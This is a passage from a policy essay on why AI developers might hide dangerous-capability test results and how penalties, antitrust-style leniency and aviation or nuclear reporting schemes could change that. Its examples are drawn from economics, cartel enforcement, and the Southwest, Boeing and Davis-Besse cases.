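In some markets, sellers disclose bad news without any legal duty. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from no apples to 100. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples would say so and charge for them, so a buyer who hears nothing can rule out 100. If a seller with 99 stayed silent, buyers would suspect he had fewer,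 so he speaks up too, and the same goes for 98 and so on down. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with buyers assuming that a silent seller's box is empty.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for anyone trying to influence a decision, including a regulated firm facing its regulator. The regulator assumes that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. If this worked for AI, the developers of the safest models would publish their results, the next safest would follow, and everyone would assume that a company that published nothing had the least safe models.

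The argument depends on the regulator being able to tell when a firm is withholding something, so the firm must in effect be able to prove that it has reported everything it knows. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a regulator with time to read only ten of 200 test results should expect the firm to report the ten most reassuring.

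Unravelling stops when outsiders don't know whether a silent party has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why managers keep quiet about things such as earnings forecasts, since outsiders can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

When some developers haven't tested their models, many of those that have can gain by hiding dangerous results. Suppose models are spread evenly along a danger scale from 0 to 100, and half of all developers have tested. Outsiders assume that each silent developer's model has the average danger of all silent developers' models. A developer with a score of 80 gains by staying silent, because the untested models bring that average down. Developers that score above about 59 stay silent, so roughly four in ten of those that tested hide their results. If nine in ten developers had tested,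 silence would be more suspicious, so the cutoff would rise to about 76 and fewer than a quarter of those that tested would hide their results.

A second obstacle is that the audience may not know what to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds that a firm is less likely to disclose an adverse effect when more of its customers are unaware of the possibility. An authority that has considered only biological weapons will not find it odd that a developer has published nothing about some other danger.

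Damages for hiding information can discourage disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models sellers who must compensate buyers if the truth comes out. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead these sellers to disclose less. Buyers expect some compensation if a silent seller has deceived them, so they pay him more, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state does not raise the price in this way.

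An authority could act like Grossman's suspicious buyer and restrict every untested model as if it had failed. Not testing would then cost the developer in the earlier example $2 billion for certain, while testing and reporting would cost $400 million on average. This would make testing worthwhile without any penalty. The authority would still have to decide what counts as a test, and a developer could again offer a weak one.

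### Duties that discourage testing

Economists have noticed that a duty to disclose can discourage people from finding things out. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) analysed testing and disclosure together, in a model where testing costs nothing. Later economists added the cost of testing and examined which disclosure rule serves the public better.

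*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news, and consumers can't distinguish it from a firm that never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, bad news reduces the firm's sales, so the information is worth less to firms and fewer acquire it. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure tells consumers everything firms know but leads firms to learn less.

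Their warning about testing applies well to AI, but their case for letting firms keep quiet does not. Voluntary disclosure helps consumers because it leads more firms to test and publish reassuring results, so people buy products they would otherwise have avoided. But a rule about dangerous capabilities is mainly meant to reveal bad news, which firms would still hide if disclosure were voluntary. The public would then benefit from secret testing mainly through the precautions developers chose to take.

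The discouragement may also be stronger for AI developers than for the firms in the model. Those firms benefit from testing even when they must publish the results, because they can set better prices once customers know the risk. In the simplest AI case, the developer gains nothing from a good result and loses $2 billion from a bad one. A bad result may not put off customers who want a powerful hacking tool.

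Economists disagree about whether sellers will test too little. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet have too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. Buyers, however, may need to be allowed to keep quiet before they will look for useful information. A developer resembles a seller who may have a defective product, so this work supports requiring developers to report their findings, even though the requirement reduces testing.

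Testing rules can leave gaps, which limits the obvious solution of requiring developers to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that requiring disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms find out, but their examples of real testing rules fall short of that. US law requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test with a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. A mattress must withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but the manufacturer need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A similar rule for AI would specify only the tests that regulators had thought of, and developers would have no legal reason to run others.

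The same problem arises when companies police their own staff. If the law punishes a company for every crime its employees commit, monitoring them deters some crimes but also uncovers others, for which the company is then punished. The company may therefore monitor too little. In the AI example, a developer that tests and hides the result is worse off than one that doesn't test, for much the same reason. Arlen (1994) named the problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) compare ways of dealing with it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*.

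Arlen and Kraakman favour a mixed rule, under which penalties start high and fall for a company that monitors, investigates and reports. Such a company still pays for the harm, with the amount scaled up to account for undetected cases, but it would pay far more if it had not monitored. Under this rule, an AI developer with a dangerous model would always do better by testing and reporting than by doing neither. Courts would have to judge whether the testing was good enough, and Arlen and Kraakman list the difficulty of specifying such duties as one drawback of relying on them.

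### Motives besides cost

Developers also care about safety, and many of their employees care about it a great deal. This gives them a strong reason to test but a weaker reason to report, because a developer can often make a model safer without telling anybody. Reporting might add safety by warning other developers or getting help from the government, but in the original example with no concealment penalty, the developer would have to value that extra safety at $1.8 billion to change its decision.

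Suppose a developer would pay $100 million to know whether its model is dangerous, partly for safety and partly because the same tests improve the product. With no penalties, it tests and hides any finding, because testing adds only $20 million to its expected costs. With an $18 billion penalty for concealment, it stops testing, because testing now adds $380 million. But if the restriction costs $200 million and the concealment penalty is $1.8 billion, testing adds $38 million, so the developer tests and reports. Ordinary good motives can therefore be enough to keep a developer testing when the restriction is mild, but can fail when it is severe.

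A company caught hiding a danger may damage its reputation and lose customers and staff, which works like a larger F. A company that reports may gain trust, which works like b, as well as publicity for having a powerful model. These effects could be worth billions to a large developer. But the public may blame a company that never tested, which adds to G, so it is hard to say whether a concern for reputation favours testing or not testing.

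A finding is harder to keep secret when more staff know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is about 10% with ten people, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. This makes reporting more attractive to a developer that already has a finding, but it also makes a finding more dangerous to have. With d at 0.4 and no penalties, testing and hiding the finding costs $160 million, while not testing costs $20 million. Raising d on its own can therefore discourage testing, as raising F can, unless staff are also likely to reveal that the company failed to test.

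Liability for harm can weaken a firm's motive to hide dangers. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a firm must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was, a duty to disclose makes no difference. Customers know they will be compensated, and the firm wants to learn about dangers because it will pay for the harm. If the firm is liable only when careless, it takes proper care, avoids liability and still has the same reasons to hide bad news.

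Neither form of liability works fully for a catastrophe. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, and the damage might exceed everything the company owns. Kaplow and Shavell cap the sanction for this reason and suggest thinking of the cap as the offender's wealth. The cap also applies to penalties for not reporting, so an $18 billion fine would deter a company worth $5 billion little more than a $5 billion fine would.

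### When nobody knows the odds

Nobody knows the true value of d, so a developer acts on its own estimate. Kaplow and Shavell say one reason people fail to report is that they underestimate the chance of detection. If a developer thinks d is 0.05 when it is really 0.1, the penalty needed in the example rises from $18 billion to $38 billion.

If a restriction would cost the developer $2 billion, a $1 million penalty for concealment won't deter it from concealing unless it thinks discovery is at least 99.95% likely. Without a penalty for not testing or a reward for reporting, a developer guided by cost alone never prefers testing and reporting to not testing, whatever q and d are, as long as an untested capability might stay hidden. Other motives may still lead it to test, but a larger concealment penalty gives it no further reason to.

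The value of q matters more if an authority fines developers for missing tests without waiting for the danger to appear. Suppose the authority always notices a missing test and the penalty for concealment is high enough to make developers report. If q is 0.2, a fine of $380 million is enough to make testing worthwhile. If q is 0.6, the fine must be $1.14 billion. A developer often has some idea of q from earlier models or informal experiments, but the authority may know only the average. A fine based on that average would persuade developers who expect a low q to test, but not those who expect a high one.

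Private suspicions of this kind also weaken the case for a simple duty to disclose. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a law article on sellers who investigate what they own, such a duty produces the best outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed. If the seller knows more than the buyer before investigating, the duty no longer produces the best outcome, and letting the seller stay silent can work better.

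## Rewarding the first developer to report

Competition authorities have long had to uncover cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Usually only a cartel's members can prove that it exists, so many authorities offer leniency to the first member to confess. That member escapes punishment, and its evidence helps to convict the others. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first, as well as that the authority will catch them. A similar policy for AI would reward the first developer to report a dangerous capability.

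### What the first confessor gets and gives

Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and executives can go to prison for it. The Justice Department's current leniency rules are in *7-3.000*, the part of its manual on criminal antitrust cases. If a company reports a cartel before the department has heard of it from anyone else, the department will not charge the company, or its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate.

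The company also owes less in civil suits. Victims of a cartel can normally claim three times their losses and collect the whole cartel's damages from any one member. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, a successful applicant owes victims only their actual losses and is no longer liable for the other members' shares. To get this reduction, it must help the victims with their claims.

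In return, the company must confess as a company and cooperate until the case is over. It must try to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. It can't have forced others to join the cartel or clearly been its leader. Since 2018 the department's model agreement has also required employees to record calls, if prosecutors ask, with other members who still think the cartel is secret.

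A company that has just found a suspicious email can't provide all this at once, so the department gives it a marker, which holds its place in the queue. To get one, the company identifies itself and the product involved, and says it has found some evidence of a crime. Nobody else can get a marker for the same cartel while the company investigates. Once the company has supplied enough information, the department gives it a conditional leniency letter, and normally issues the final letter after prosecuting the other cartel members.

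A company can still qualify for leniency after an investigation has begun if it is the first to qualify and the department lacks the evidence to convict it, but its staff are then no longer guaranteed protection. Companies that come later can't get leniency, but Petkoski, Modell and colleagues (2025) note in *Cartels 2025* that they can generally get better treatment by cooperating early and fully.

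Before 1993, leniency was much less certain because prosecutors decided case by case, and they received about one application a year. A company had to hand over evidence against itself before it knew whether it would benefit, so a cautious lawyer would often have advised silence. Under the US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* of August 1993, leniency "will be granted" to a company that comes forward before an investigation begins and meets six conditions. The policy also automatically protected staff who confessed with the company, and allowed leniency after an investigation had begun.

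### Why cartel members confess

Suppose two companies run a cartel, and each would pay a $100 million fine if convicted. If both stay silent, each earns another $50 million from the cartel but has a 20% chance of paying the fine, for an average gain of $30 million. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays $100 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses $50 million on average.

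| Results in $ millions | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A +30, B +30 | A −100, B 0 |
| A confesses | A 0, B −100 | A −50, B −50 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A does better to stay silent too. But if A thinks B has more than a 37.5% chance of confessing, A does better to confess. Without leniency, A would pay the full fine if it confessed, whatever B did, so it would never confess.

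The authority's ability to find cartels also matters. If the chance of conviction were 60% instead of 20%, two silent companies would each lose $10 million on average, and A would do better to confess even if it trusted B completely. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) describes a model by the economist Joseph Harrington with the same pattern. Cartels are stable and nobody confesses when detection is unlikely, but when it is likely enough, they collapse and every member rushes to confess.

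### Evidence from real cartels

Researchers can't count secret cartels, so they have to infer the effect of leniency from the cartels authorities discover. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first, as the authority catches more of the cartels that already exist. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should then fall because there are fewer to find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model of this kind on all the US cartel charges filed over 20 years. Discoveries rose after the 1993 reform and then fell, which is consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. The later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better.

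European results suggest that guaranteeing immunity matters. The first EU programme, from 1996, did not guarantee it, and a study by Steffen Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence. In February 2002 the European Commission promised to waive the whole fine for the first company to provide evidence before an investigation. Zhou reports that the Commission had received an early application in 24% of the cartels it detected before this change, and that the share nearly tripled afterwards.

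But the race to confess is slower than officials and lawyers often say. Of 338 applications in the Commission's decisions from 1996 to 2014, 54% arrived after an investigation had opened. Successive applications in the same cartel were about 32 weeks apart on average. Zhou also found that opening an investigation did not increase the rate of confessions in the market under investigation, but did increase it in other markets where one of the same companies belonged to a cartel, presumably because those cartels now looked less safe.

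### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) could count every cartel because they created the market. They paid 390 people in Stockholm and Rome to play in pairs as competing firms. In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. If both chose the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both chose 9, each earned 180. But if one player chose 7 and the partner chose 9, the player earned 296 and the partner earned 20.

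Players formed a cartel if they agreed to discuss prices. In every version except the one without penalties, an unreported cartel had a 10% chance of being detected in each round, and each member of a detected cartel was fined 200 points. Players could report the cartel secretly, before seeing each other's prices, or openly afterwards. With fines alone, a player who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a player who was the only one to report paid no fine, and with a reward that player also received the partner's fine.

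| Rules | Pairs in a cartel, average round | Cartels reported, per round | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 96% | Not possible | 4.9 |
| Fines | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Fines and leniency | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Fines, leniency and a reward | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone. Under leniency, players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel 70% of the time, and pairs rarely formed a cartel again after such a betrayal. However, the average price was about the same as with no penalties, because the cartels that survived charged more. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players stuck to their agreements because they feared that a betrayal would start a long price war. If the same is true of AI developers, leniency could reduce the number that hide findings but make the remaining ones more careful.

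Students playing for about €25 are a rough substitute for companies with lawyers and shareholders. Still, the experiment and the studies of real cartels both suggest that a guaranteed reward can make cartel members less willing to rely on one another to stay silent.

### The fall in applications

The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that companies' applications for leniency fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021 in the organisation's member jurisdictions, which are mostly wealthy countries. A common explanation is that confessing now exposes companies to expensive lawsuits from customers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Cartel Enforcement Policy and Practice* links the decline in Europe from 2014 mainly to an EU directive that made such lawsuits easier. It also mentions the burden of applying in several countries and companies' belief that authorities are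 unlikely to catch them.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The decline accelerated in several places that had recently introduced private claims, but it was similarly steep in the United States, where victims have been able to sue for much longer (Competition Policy International, 2022). The decline may also have eased in Europe, where the Commission received twice as many applications in 2022 as in 2021, according to Allen & Overy's *General downturn in immunity/leniency cases continues*.

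Even if a competition authority promises not to prosecute a company that reports, customers can still sue it. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability would be left with an even larger burden, because the authority it reports to would be reluctant to waive the restrictions that the report triggers.

### Four premises for an AI version

Nobody seems to have proposed a full leniency programme for AI. Existing proposals for reporting dangerous capabilities mostly concern who should hear of a finding and how quickly, and the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett designed rely on public pressure, contractual penalties or fines. The argument for copying antitrust leniency would need four premises:

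1. Several developers hold the same finding.
2. Each fears that another will report first.
3. The reward for reporting first outweighs the restriction.
4. The authority can verify the report.

Members of a cartel hold evidence against one another because they took part in the same crime, but AI developers test their own models, and a finding about one model proves nothing about another. Still, similar models often reach similar abilities within months of each other. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts Chinese developers only months behind American ones, and warns that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 may soon be available to criminals. Several developers will therefore often end up with similar findings, though the leading developer may be alone for the first few months, when an early warning would be most useful.

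A developer has reason to fear a rival's report only if that report would expose its own finding. A cartel member's confession exposes the other members because it names them, but a report about an AI model would expose rivals' findings only if the authority responded by testing every similar model. Zhou's finding that a raid in one market prompts confessions in others suggests that such a response could work. But a developer that doesn't know what its rivals have found may feel little pressure to report, and even cartel members often wait months to confess.

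The premise about the reward is by far the weakest. The US Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* page describes the programme as tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, which are all crimes. A developer commits no crime when its model turns out to be good at hacking. If it reports this on the day it finds out, it has broken no rule, so the authority has no punishment to waive.

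A cartel member that confesses loses its future profits from the cartel, which were worth $50 million in the two-company example, but it avoids a $100 million fine. A developer that reports first would lose $2 billion from the restriction in the earlier example and would avoid no fine. The OECD associates effective leniency with strong detection and severe sanctions, and AI authorities so far have little of either.

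Verification may be easier than it looks, at least when a developer reports its own model, because a successful demonstration proves that the model has the capability. For example, the developer could show officials the model breaking into a test network. Officials would find it harder to verify a report that the developer cannot rule out a danger, and hardest to verify a report about a rival's model, which they and the reporting developer may both be unable to test.

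### What an authority could offer instead

Immunity for earlier reporting breaches is the closest match to antitrust leniency. Suppose a developer hid a finding in March and reconsiders in June. The restriction triggered by disclosure would cost it $2 billion, and the penalty for concealment is another $2 billion. Without immunity, confessing costs the full $4 billion, while silence costs that much only if somebody finds out, so the developer never saves money by confessing. Immunity cuts the cost of confessing to $2 billion, which is less than the expected cost of silence if the chance of discovery is more than one half. Environmental regulators make a similar offer when they waive penalties for companies that audit themselves and report what they find.

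This offer of immunity is worth only as much as the penalty it removes, so it would mean little under a law with a $1 million fine. It also gives developers a reason to hide findings at first if they expect to confess later without penalty. US antitrust rules limit such delays by granting immunity only to a company that reports promptly once it discovers the crime. That is reasonable for a company whose sales staff fixed prices without its knowledge. But an AI developer usually knows of a finding as soon as its testers do, so the same condition would exclude almost every developer that needed immunity. A better rule might reduce the immunity with each week of delay.

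The US condition that denies leniency to a cartel's leader would also work badly for AI developers. The developer with the most advanced model is likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and the authority needs that developer's report most.

The authority could also let the first reporter resume work earlier. Suppose the $2 billion restriction is a ten-month halt that costs $200 million a month. Resuming two months early would be worth $400 million to the developer, and more if its rivals were still halted. But if the developer's safeguards weren't ready, the authority would be accepting the danger it wanted to prevent in exchange for information. A safer option would be to put the first reporter at the front of the queue for review and hold every developer to the same standard. This would save the developer only the time it would otherwise have spent waiting for review.

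Help with safeguards avoids that conflict. Government specialists could share secret intelligence about likely attackers, test the developer's fixes, or help it protect its model's weights. This would make the model safer and end the restriction sooner. But such help would work poorly as a reward for reporting first, because an authority would probably not want to refuse it to the second developer with a dangerous model. It would be better to offer it to every developer that reports.

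Cash is the simplest reward. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who provides hard information about an undetected cartel. In July 2025 the United States launched a programme to reward individuals who report antitrust crimes, according to Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*. But paying a developer enough to offset a restriction that costs it $2 billion would be hard to defend politically, and could make a dangerous model a source of income.

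### One developer, then three

Leniency does very little to encourage reporting when only one developer has a finding and its chance of being caught concealing it is one in ten. With the $2 billion penalty for concealment, staying silent costs the developer $400 million on average, while reporting costs it $2 billion. It has no rival, so a reward for reporting first gives it no reason to hurry. To close the gap, the authority would have to offer $1.6 billion in benefits or cancel eight months of the ten-month halt.

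Now suppose three developers have similar models and each has found the same capability. The restriction applies only to developers whose own models have reached the threshold. If one developer reports, the authority tests the other two models and has a 90% chance of finding the capability in each. If nobody reports, the chance stays at 10%.

| What a developer expects of its two rivals | Chance of discovery if it stays silent | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
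|---|---|---|---|
| Neither will report | 10% | $0.4bn | $2bn |
| Each has a 30% chance of reporting | 51% | $2.03bn | $2bn |
| Both will report | 90% | $3.6bn | $2bn |

As in a cartel, silence costs a developer less than reporting if it expects its rivals to stay silent. Reporting becomes cheaper once the developer thinks each rival has about a 29% chance of reporting. A $400 million benefit for reporting first would lower that threshold to about 21%, provided the developer could count on being first.

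Most of the pressure in this example comes from the tests that follow a report, not the prize. If the authority did not test the other models, the chance of discovery would stay at 10% and each developer would do better to keep quiet, whatever it expected the others to do. The follow-up tests also put pressure on a developer that avoided testing its own model, as long as the law penalises it for not testing.

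In practice, the three developers might only suspect that their models are dangerous. A reward for reporting first could then lead them to report before they had finished testing. A marker would help by holding a developer's place for perhaps 30 days while it completed its tests. To get one, the developer would name the model and the suspected capability. It would have to finish the tests to claim the reward, so it would have a reason to look for the danger instead of avoiding it. Until the tests were done, the authority could require precautions such as keeping the model off the internet.

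The race could also make developers more secretive with one another, because a company that shares a worrying result with a rival gives the rival a chance to report first. According to Just Security, US developers already fail to work together to stop foreign companies from copying their models' abilities. A race to report might make other safety cooperation harder too.

### Reports meant to stop rivals

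Alaga and Schuett warned that a company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back, and a prize would make this more tempting. The danger is greatest if one report restricts all developers at once. A company that was about to stop for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, could then halt its competitors by exaggerating a finding, and lose little itself.

Bigoni and colleagues saw players abuse a reward in much this way. When the reward was available, players reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first round, and many had apparently formed the cartel only to betray their partner and collect the money. An AI developer might similarly train a model to do something alarming in order to be the first to report it.

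A company could also report something minor to protect something valuable. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, show that when an authority links leniency across products, companies may form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products and confess to those, which can reduce their risk of conviction in the more valuable ones. A developer might similarly report a modest hacking ability in an old model, earn a reputation for candour and say nothing about its newest model. An authority could make any reward depend on a full account of all the developer's models, and withdraw it if an omission came to light.

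The authority could deal with false reports by restricting only the reporting developer until it had tested other developers' models, and by paying nothing until it had confirmed the finding. It could also punish developers for reports they knew to be false. But it would have to avoid punishing honest mistakes, because otherwise a developer with an ambiguous result would have another reason to delay reporting it.

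## Non-punitive reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Leniency is designed for companies that have deliberately broken the law together. Aviation regulators, by contrast, need pilots, mechanics and controllers to report honest mistakes that nobody else notices, and these people may keep quiet if a report could cost them their licences. Since the 1970s the US regulator has therefore promised not to punish most people who report. Nuclear regulators combine a similar idea with compulsory reports. In both industries, though, companies have misled the regulator for commercial reasons, and an AI developer with a dangerous model is in a position closer to theirs than to that of a pilot reporting a mistake.

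### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to TWA's.

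The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a voluntary reporting programme and asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as saying that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system. NASA can neither fine a pilot nor suspend a licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

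Each report has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. They remove everything that could identify the people involved, then send the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, and it destroys the original report once an anonymized version is ready for the database.

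FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend the reporter's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
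- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who fears that somebody noticed a mistake can therefore file a report as insurance. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

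In the late 1970s the FAA thought the immunity was stopping it from enforcing its rules, and its head proposed to cut the immunity back. The reaction was immediate and hostile, and he modified the proposal.

In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. By 2025 the average was 11,000, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and sent 36 hazard alerts. ASRS can't order anyone to act on an alert, but airports and the FAA often respond, for example by repainting a confusing taxiway marking or correcting a chart.

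Judging by these numbers, people seem to trust the system, but NASA says it is impossible to know how many accidents the system has prevented. A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. When staff at charter airlines filed fewer reports to a separate programme in 2025, the foundation that runs it said flying might have become safer, or staff might have stopped taking part.

### Airline programmes and just culture

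That separate programme is one of the Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which staff report to their own employer under an agreement with the FAA. More than 500 aviation organisations have such agreements, according to Air Facts Journal. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the union decides whether to accept each report. If it does, the employee normally gets training or advice instead of punishment. The regulator does see these reports, so employees have to trust the committee's rules.

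Airlines can also report their own violations through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. If the FAA accepts a disclosure, the airline pays no penalty, but it must correct the underlying cause.

Safety specialists call the principle behind these programmes "just culture". Employees should be able to report honest errors, such as misreading an altitude, without punishment, but this protection should not cover someone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, such as flying drunk. Many cases fall in between, as when a mechanic skips a step that everyone on the shift skips. The usual response is to coach the mechanic and find out why people skip the step. The psychologist James Reason popularised a test for such cases, based on whether an equally qualified colleague would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will probably change little.

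In AI, just culture would protect a researcher who set up an evaluation badly, but not a manager who weakened it to keep the score below a threshold. But Reason's test gives the wrong answer if the whole company weakens its evaluations, because it excuses anyone whose colleagues would have done the same. The fault then lies with the company, and forgiving individual staff does not correct it.

### Southwest's missed inspections

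In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told its FAA inspector the next day.

FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft, but the inspector encouraged the airline to use the voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) found that the aircraft made 1,451 more flights over the next eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Partway through that period, Southwest formally stated that it was complying with the rule. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

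The case became public because two other FAA inspectors complained, and it led to congressional hearings in 2008 and a proposed fine of more than $10 million. The Office of Inspector General blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the airline and the local FAA office. A single inspector could accept and close a disclosure without a supervisor reviewing it. Southwest's manager for these disclosures had been an FAA inspector at that office and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The FAA also kept accepting disclosures of similar violations without checking that Southwest had fixed the cause.

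The Office of Inspector General recommended a second review of each disclosure and proof of a lasting fix. The FAA agreed to both but refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors. A later FAA investigation found that its Southwest office had again wrongly accepted events into a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019.

The inspector treated the disclosure as if it settled both whether to waive the fine and whether the aircraft could fly, though the first decision should not have affected the second. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it promised not to punish developers that disclosed a dangerous capability and then became reluctant to restrict their models. It would be safer to have one official decide on the penalty and another on the restriction.

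### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Southwest did tell someone at the FAA about its violation, but Boeing withheld information about its 737 MAX that affected how much training the plane's pilots would need.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Its faulty activation contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. The two pilots learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not correct it. The FAA's training report then omitted MCAS, as did airlines' manuals. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

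Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. A full account of MCAS could therefore have cost Boeing a lot of money, although it would not have been evidence of any offence.

ASRS was little help before the first crash, because airline pilots can't report a hazard in a system they have never heard of. Similarly, users of an AI model may report what it does to them, but they don't know what results its developer saw before release.

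### Compulsory reports and peer review at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the operators of US nuclear plants less choice about what to report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, operators must send a written report within 60 days of discovering any of a long list of events, including a shutdown required by the plant's operating rules, serious damage to a safety barrier, and any condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. They must also report urgent events by telephone, and call again immediately if the plant's condition gets worse.

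The written report must explain what caused each failure, how the operator discovered it, what the consequences could have been, and what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. It must also mention any similar events the operator knows of at the same plant. An AI authority could usefully copy the requirement to explain discovery. If a developer had to say when and how it learned of a capability, the answer might show that it had tested late, or that a customer had found the capability first.

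The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduces penalties for operators that find their own violations. *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the credits the NRC gives for identifying a problem and for correcting it promptly and thoroughly. In the standard calculation, an operator with both credits pays nothing, an operator with one pays the base fine, and an operator with neither pays twice that. The NRC normally just records the least serious violations and their correction. It treats wilful violations more harshly.

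These credits make it cheaper to admit a violation, but they don't reduce the cost of a shutdown. An operator that expects a $100,000 fine and a month without electricity sales will worry much more about the lost sales.

The industry also inspects itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, so staff can speak more freely to the visitors. A bad grade still hurts a plant's operator, because other companies' chief executives hear about it and the industry's mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to refuse public requests for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

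Operators accept this partly because an accident at one plant could bring tougher rules or closure for all of them. AI developers share a similar interest. But when INPO began, most US utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer visiting from another utility was unlikely to help it take customers away. AI developers compete directly, so an AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors who did not work for any of them.

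### Davis-Besse

The most serious safety problem at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island developed at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, despite compulsory reports and peer review. In August 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through a reactor's lid, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or justify waiting. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant stopped to refuel at the end of March. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company had estimated that stopping in January would keep the plant offline for 45 days instead of 34 and add costs, mainly for replacement electricity.

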